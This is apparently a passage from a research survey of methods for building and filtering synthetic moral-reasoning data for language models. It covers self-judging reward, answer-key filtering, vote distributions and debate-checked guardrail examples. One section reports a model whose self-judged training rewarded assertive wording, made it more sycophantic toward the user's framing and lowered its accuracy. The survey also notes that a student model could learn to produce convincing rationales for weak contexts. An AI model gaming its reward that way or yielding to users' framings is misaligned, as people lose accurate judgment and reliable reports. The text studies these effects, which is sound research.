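The system in the third row writes questions with 14 different openings, such as "what" or "who", and asks the one that scores highest. It flips Delphi's verdict 12 points more often than the model fine-tuned without the reward, but people's ratings are only one point higher. Always asking "why" gets ratings from people that are at least as high.

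ClarifyDelphi uses the same score and gains ten points in human evaluation. This may be because reinforcement learning learns what raises divergence across many situations, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original way of asking. Taking the highest-scoring output for each situation is more likely to select Delphi's mistakes. But the two systems also generate questions differently, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gain. Pyatkin and colleagues warn that relying too much on Delphi's output can spread its errors.

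### Keeping reasoning that reaches a known answer

Moral dilemmas usually have no answer key, which makes it hard to discard bad reasoning automatically. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) get around this by describing a character's values and asking whether an act is acceptable from that character's perspective.

In one of their cases, off-duty firefighters in Oregon cut down 25 trees, and their chief thought they could all take some of the wood home. A state ethics commission reprimanded the chief, who blamed a miscommunication. People can disagree about whether the chief deserved punishment, but the intended answer is "ambiguous" because the character in this case cares deeply about both ethical conduct in public service and forgiving honest mistakes. An untrained model mentioned only reasons for punishment and answered "yes".

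To make training data, the researchers took values from the questionnaire of the World Values Survey, an international opinion study, and picked three at random for each side of a dilemma. The language model Qwen3-32B wrote a dilemma around these values, then created five characters whose priorities should make the answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". This produced 500 dilemmas and 2,500 characters in each of six languages.

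The model being trained first selects relevant ideas, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, from a list of 37, and then reasons from them to an answer. Lee and colleagues keep the reasoning only if the answer matches the intended one. They include equal numbers of each of the three answers and fine-tune the model on its own retained reasoning. The procedure resembles one round of the 2023 loop, except that an answer key replaces the critic in deciding which outputs to keep.

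The trained system, MET-D, raised the F1 score, averaged over the three answers, by a mean of 3.71 points across three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on a test set in the same format. Qwen3-4B scored 58.81 originally, 58.75 with the list of ideas but no training, 61.37 with training but no list, and 62.80 with both, so most of the gain came from training. Scores also rose by an average of 4.23 points on a different set of cases with clear yes-or-no answers, so the models had learned more than the format.

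The method makes it possible to check whether a conclusion follows from stated values, but not whether those values are good. If a character puts loyalty to a gang above strangers' lives, the correct answer is the one that follows from that ranking.

It also assumes that each description settles the answer. To check this for *CLASH* (2025), the earlier English dataset whose format Lee and colleagues copied, three students annotated the items without knowing the intended answers. The labels in the new training data come directly from the instructions Qwen3-32B was given for writing each character, without human annotation.

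A further assumption is that reasoning is good if it reaches the right answer. With only three possible answers, many bad arguments will pass. If a model reasons well 40 percent of the time, always reaching the right answer when it does, and otherwise guesses at random, it will be right 60 percent of the time. A third of the reasoning the filter keeps will come from guesses.

Lee and colleagues found some improvement in the reasoning itself. In small samples of 20 cases per language, the share of selected ideas that the model actually used rose from 52 to 61 percent in English, by a similar amount in Hindi, and by less in Chinese. They caution that a model can use more ideas without weighing them against each other, and they found cases where it mentioned more ideas but didn't reconcile them. One of the three models, Gemma3-4B, also lost about five points on another dataset with ambiguous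 cases, because training had made it more inclined to answer "yes" or "no".

### Letting a model judge its own arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a model for arguing well, without using an answer key. They assumed that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well.

The researchers trained Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google, on 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. Each dilemma involves two duties, and the researchers used a logic program to confirm that no action could fulfill both as they had encoded them. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical frameworks in turn, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. It wrote eight arguments at a time, then compared every pair in both orders, which took 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won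 more comparisons earned a higher reward.

The model was a reasonable judge of arguments at the start. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it preferred the same one in both orders about two thirds of the time, and in those cases it agreed with human ratings 78.5 percent of the time. But training on its judgments had mixed effects:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
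| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. It accepted the user's framing more often, and the rise was bigger, at 4.3 points, when a larger model scored the same answers. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points on fables, the only one of these tests with an answer key.

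These results make sense because the reward favored words such as "must" and "should" more than any other language feature the researchers tracked, and did not check the verdict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, the one in the user's question. Four examples in the prompt had a similar effect without any training. They cut reordering flips to 2.1 percent but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29 percent.

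The evidence comes from one small model, with a single training run per setup. But the same split between consistency and judgment appeared in two variants of the training, one that used synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning.

The judge was the same model, so training changed it too. It became less consistent as a judge of arguments, even though its own verdicts became more consistent. The share of pairs on which it had no stable preference rose from 33.5 to 47.3 percent. When it did have a stable preference, it agreed with people about as often as before.

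The moral loop would be vulnerable to the same problem if the student judged its own contexts. The input assigns the student a direction to argue for, much as the researchers assigned Gemma a framework, and the student has to make a case whether or not a good one exists. Rewarding the most convincing case could produce better-sounding rationales for equally weak contexts. The 2023 critic is partly protected from this because it isn't given the rationale and doesn't change between rounds.

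### Why self-checking may work better in mathematics

*Self-Verified Distillation* reports better results from a model that judges its own work. The model writes eight solutions to each question and checks each one in three ways. It first tries to reconstruct the question from the solution and compares it with the original, then checks the facts and logic, and finally checks whether the answer is correct. It repeats each check five times, and a solution enters the training data only if it passes every time.

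The table shows the average gain in accuracy on two test sets per subject, in percentage points.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

When *Self-Verified Distillation* replaced the three checks with a single question about whether the solution was correct, the 4-billion-parameter model's gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points.

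Some of the difference in results from the study of moral arguments may come from the two studies' methods rather than their subjects. In one study, the model judged whether answers were correct and was fine-tuned once on those that passed. In the study of moral arguments, the model was trained by reinforcement learning, with a judge that chose the better argument and changed throughout training.

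Still, moral cases may well be harder. A model can often catch a mistake in a calculation by substituting the answer back into the equation, but a bad moral context may conflict only with people's reactions. If a model wrongly thinks that a person's poverty makes giving them money worse, it will probably make the same mistake when it judges contexts.

Repeating the check doesn't solve this. Suppose that five independent calls must all accept a context. If the model is unsure about a bad context and accepts it 30 percent of the time, it passes all five calls only about 0.2 percent of the time (0.3⁵). But a bad context that fits one of the model's firm misconceptions might be accepted 95 percent of the time on each call, and it would pass all five 77 percent of the time. A good but unusual context with a 70 percent chance on each call would pass only 17 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity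 therefore removes most random errors, but it keeps most systematic ones and rejects most good contexts that the model is unsure about.

Self-checking also assumes that a model is better at recognizing good answers than at writing them. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent work that casts doubt on whether this is generally true. Rudinger and colleagues found a large advantage of this kind for social norms, but their classifier was trained on human labels. Their result supports using a trained critic but provides little evidence about whether a model without that training can grade its own contexts.

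### Learning from the whole distribution of human votes

Morlat and colleagues use a method called COMETH to group scenarios by their votes. The scenarios cover six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and illegal protest. Each of the 101 participants judged 50 of the 300 scenarios, so each scenario has about 17 judgments.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward the barn late at night. About 18 percent of participants blamed the farmer, 24 percent were neutral and 59 percent supported the shooting. The program compares this distribution with those of the existing groups of scenarios for the same action, using the same KL measure as ClarifyDelphi's reward. The scenario joins the closest group if the difference is less than 0.12. Otherwise the program starts a new group. The farmer's scenario differs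 from the closest group by about 0.06, so it joins that group.

Chance alone would also produce about that difference with 17 raters. By a standard approximation, the votes on a scenario that truly belongs to a group would differ from the group's distribution by 0.06 on average, and by more than the 0.12 limit about one time in eight. A later step merges similar groups, which should remove many of the false groups. When Morlat and colleagues gave the program noisy samples from a single distribution, it correctly found only one group.

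A language model then lists features that the scenarios in a group share, such as "armed attacker", and the program learns how strongly each feature predicts membership. Using these features, the program matched the majority judgment about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the same language models when asked directly. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the directly prompted models did no better than random guessing among three verdicts, which would be right about a third of the time, and they hadn't learned from the participants' votes.

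The groups also don't show why people voted as they did. The program would put two killings with identical votes together even if people voted that way on one because the victim was dangerous and on the other because the killer was a frightened child. Machidon keeps some of this information by recording how often annotators chose each moral reason, and uses the majority verdict only as a practical point of comparison.

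Votes also don't show who disagrees with whom. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes a classifier that learns how each annotator labels text. It predicted individual annotators' labels better than a standard model did, which is evidence that disagreement about moral text is partly systematic. However, it needs the annotator's identity as an input, and it doesn't generalize well to a single combined label.

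The main obstacle to using COMETH in the moral loop is the cost of collecting votes on every action. Its participants were mostly French and Spanish, so its groups may also differ from those American crowdworkers would produce.

### Requiring agreement after a debate

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a debate between language models to check synthetic examples. It trains *guardrails*, small classifiers that detect whether a text breaks a given rule, such as a ban on disclosing individual employees' GPS coordinates.

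A generator model lists the dimensions along which cases can vary, then a range of possibilities for each. It picks one possibility and a label at random and writes a difficult case to fit them, with a reason for the label. An "advocate" model defends the label and never changes its position. Two judges give their own verdicts, read the arguments and can change their minds in a second round. The example enters the training data only if both judges agree with the label. If they don't, the generator uses their objections to rewrite the case and tries again, up to a limit.

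A classifier trained on the debated examples was 85 percent accurate on test cases from human-curated data. Accuracy was 58 percent when the examples weren't checked, and 53 percent when a single model criticized and revised its own examples. Mazza and Levi think a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgment.

These results show that checking mattered a lot for these tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of debate. The researchers didn't test two judges who vote without hearing an advocate. Some or all of the gain could come from having separate judges, or from rewriting the rejected cases.

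Debate could be riskier for moral contexts than for guardrails. The advocate defends the label whether it is right or wrong, so a judge that changes sides may have been persuaded by a bad argument. A guardrail judge can compare the argument with a written rule. For a moral context, the advocate would always argue that it has the requested effect, and no rule would determine whether it does. The judges and the generator are also the same model, GPT-5-mini, so they may share misconceptions.

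Requiring agreement would also remove contested cases. In one of Mazza and Levi's examples, a customer asks whether adding more parts to a bet raises the payout, then asks whether doing so lowers the payout. The judges disagreed about whether this counts as repeating the same message, so the generator replaced one question with an unrelated one. Such a replacement is sensible when the aim is a clear label. But if judges disagree about whether a close friendship makes reporting a thief better or worse, the disagreement is worth recording.

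### What could carry over to contexts

The following suggestions are inferences from these methods' results on other tasks.

ClarifyDelphi's comparison of verdicts could help select contexts that overturn a judgment. A model could judge the action with and without the context, and the loop could keep only contexts that reverse the verdict. The critic would still have to check the direction, and the loop would need a separate plausibility check, since extreme contexts would change verdicts most easily. People should also rate the results, because Delphi's flip rate rose much faster than human ratings when a system selected for flips.

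Disputed contexts could be usable if the student's input specified which values take priority. With loyalty or impartiality specified as coming first, a close friendship with the thief could be a valid context in either direction, and the majority wouldn't have to choose between them. This would also avoid the gradual loss of disputed contexts that comes from alternating between critics. The "ambiguous" label could be adapted to teach the student that some facts have no clear effect.

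The check that reconstructs a question from its solution suggests a test for trivial contexts that would take little compute. A model could see the action and the context, then guess whether the student had been told to make the action better or worse. "While in a relationship" gives little indication of which direction the student was given for staying up all night, so the guesses should be split about evenly. The test would also catch some contexts that have the opposite of the intended effect, but not those that reflect a misconception shared by the student and the guessing model.

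The critic could be trained on the distribution of raters' votes instead of the majority label. Three raters judged each of 20,000 contexts, for a total of 60,000 ratings. That would be enough to collect 17 ratings for each of about 3,500 contexts, which would distinguish a nearly even split from broad agreement. But a critic trained on fewer contexts might recognize fewer kinds of mistake, so it may be best to collect three ratings for most contexts and more for disputed ones.

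BARRED's list of dimensions may be its most promising part. Mazza and Levi found that accuracy rose as they drew on more possibilities, though each addition helped less. For moral contexts, the dimensions could be kinds of reason, such as consent, need, fairness and promises. Asking the student for one context of each kind would address the repeated reasons that the redundancy filter misses. Some kinds won't apply to a given action, so the student would need to be able to skip them.

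If developers also adopted the debate, they could give each direction its own advocate, so that the judges see arguments for and against the requested effect. They could then send any contexts the judges still disagree on to human raters.
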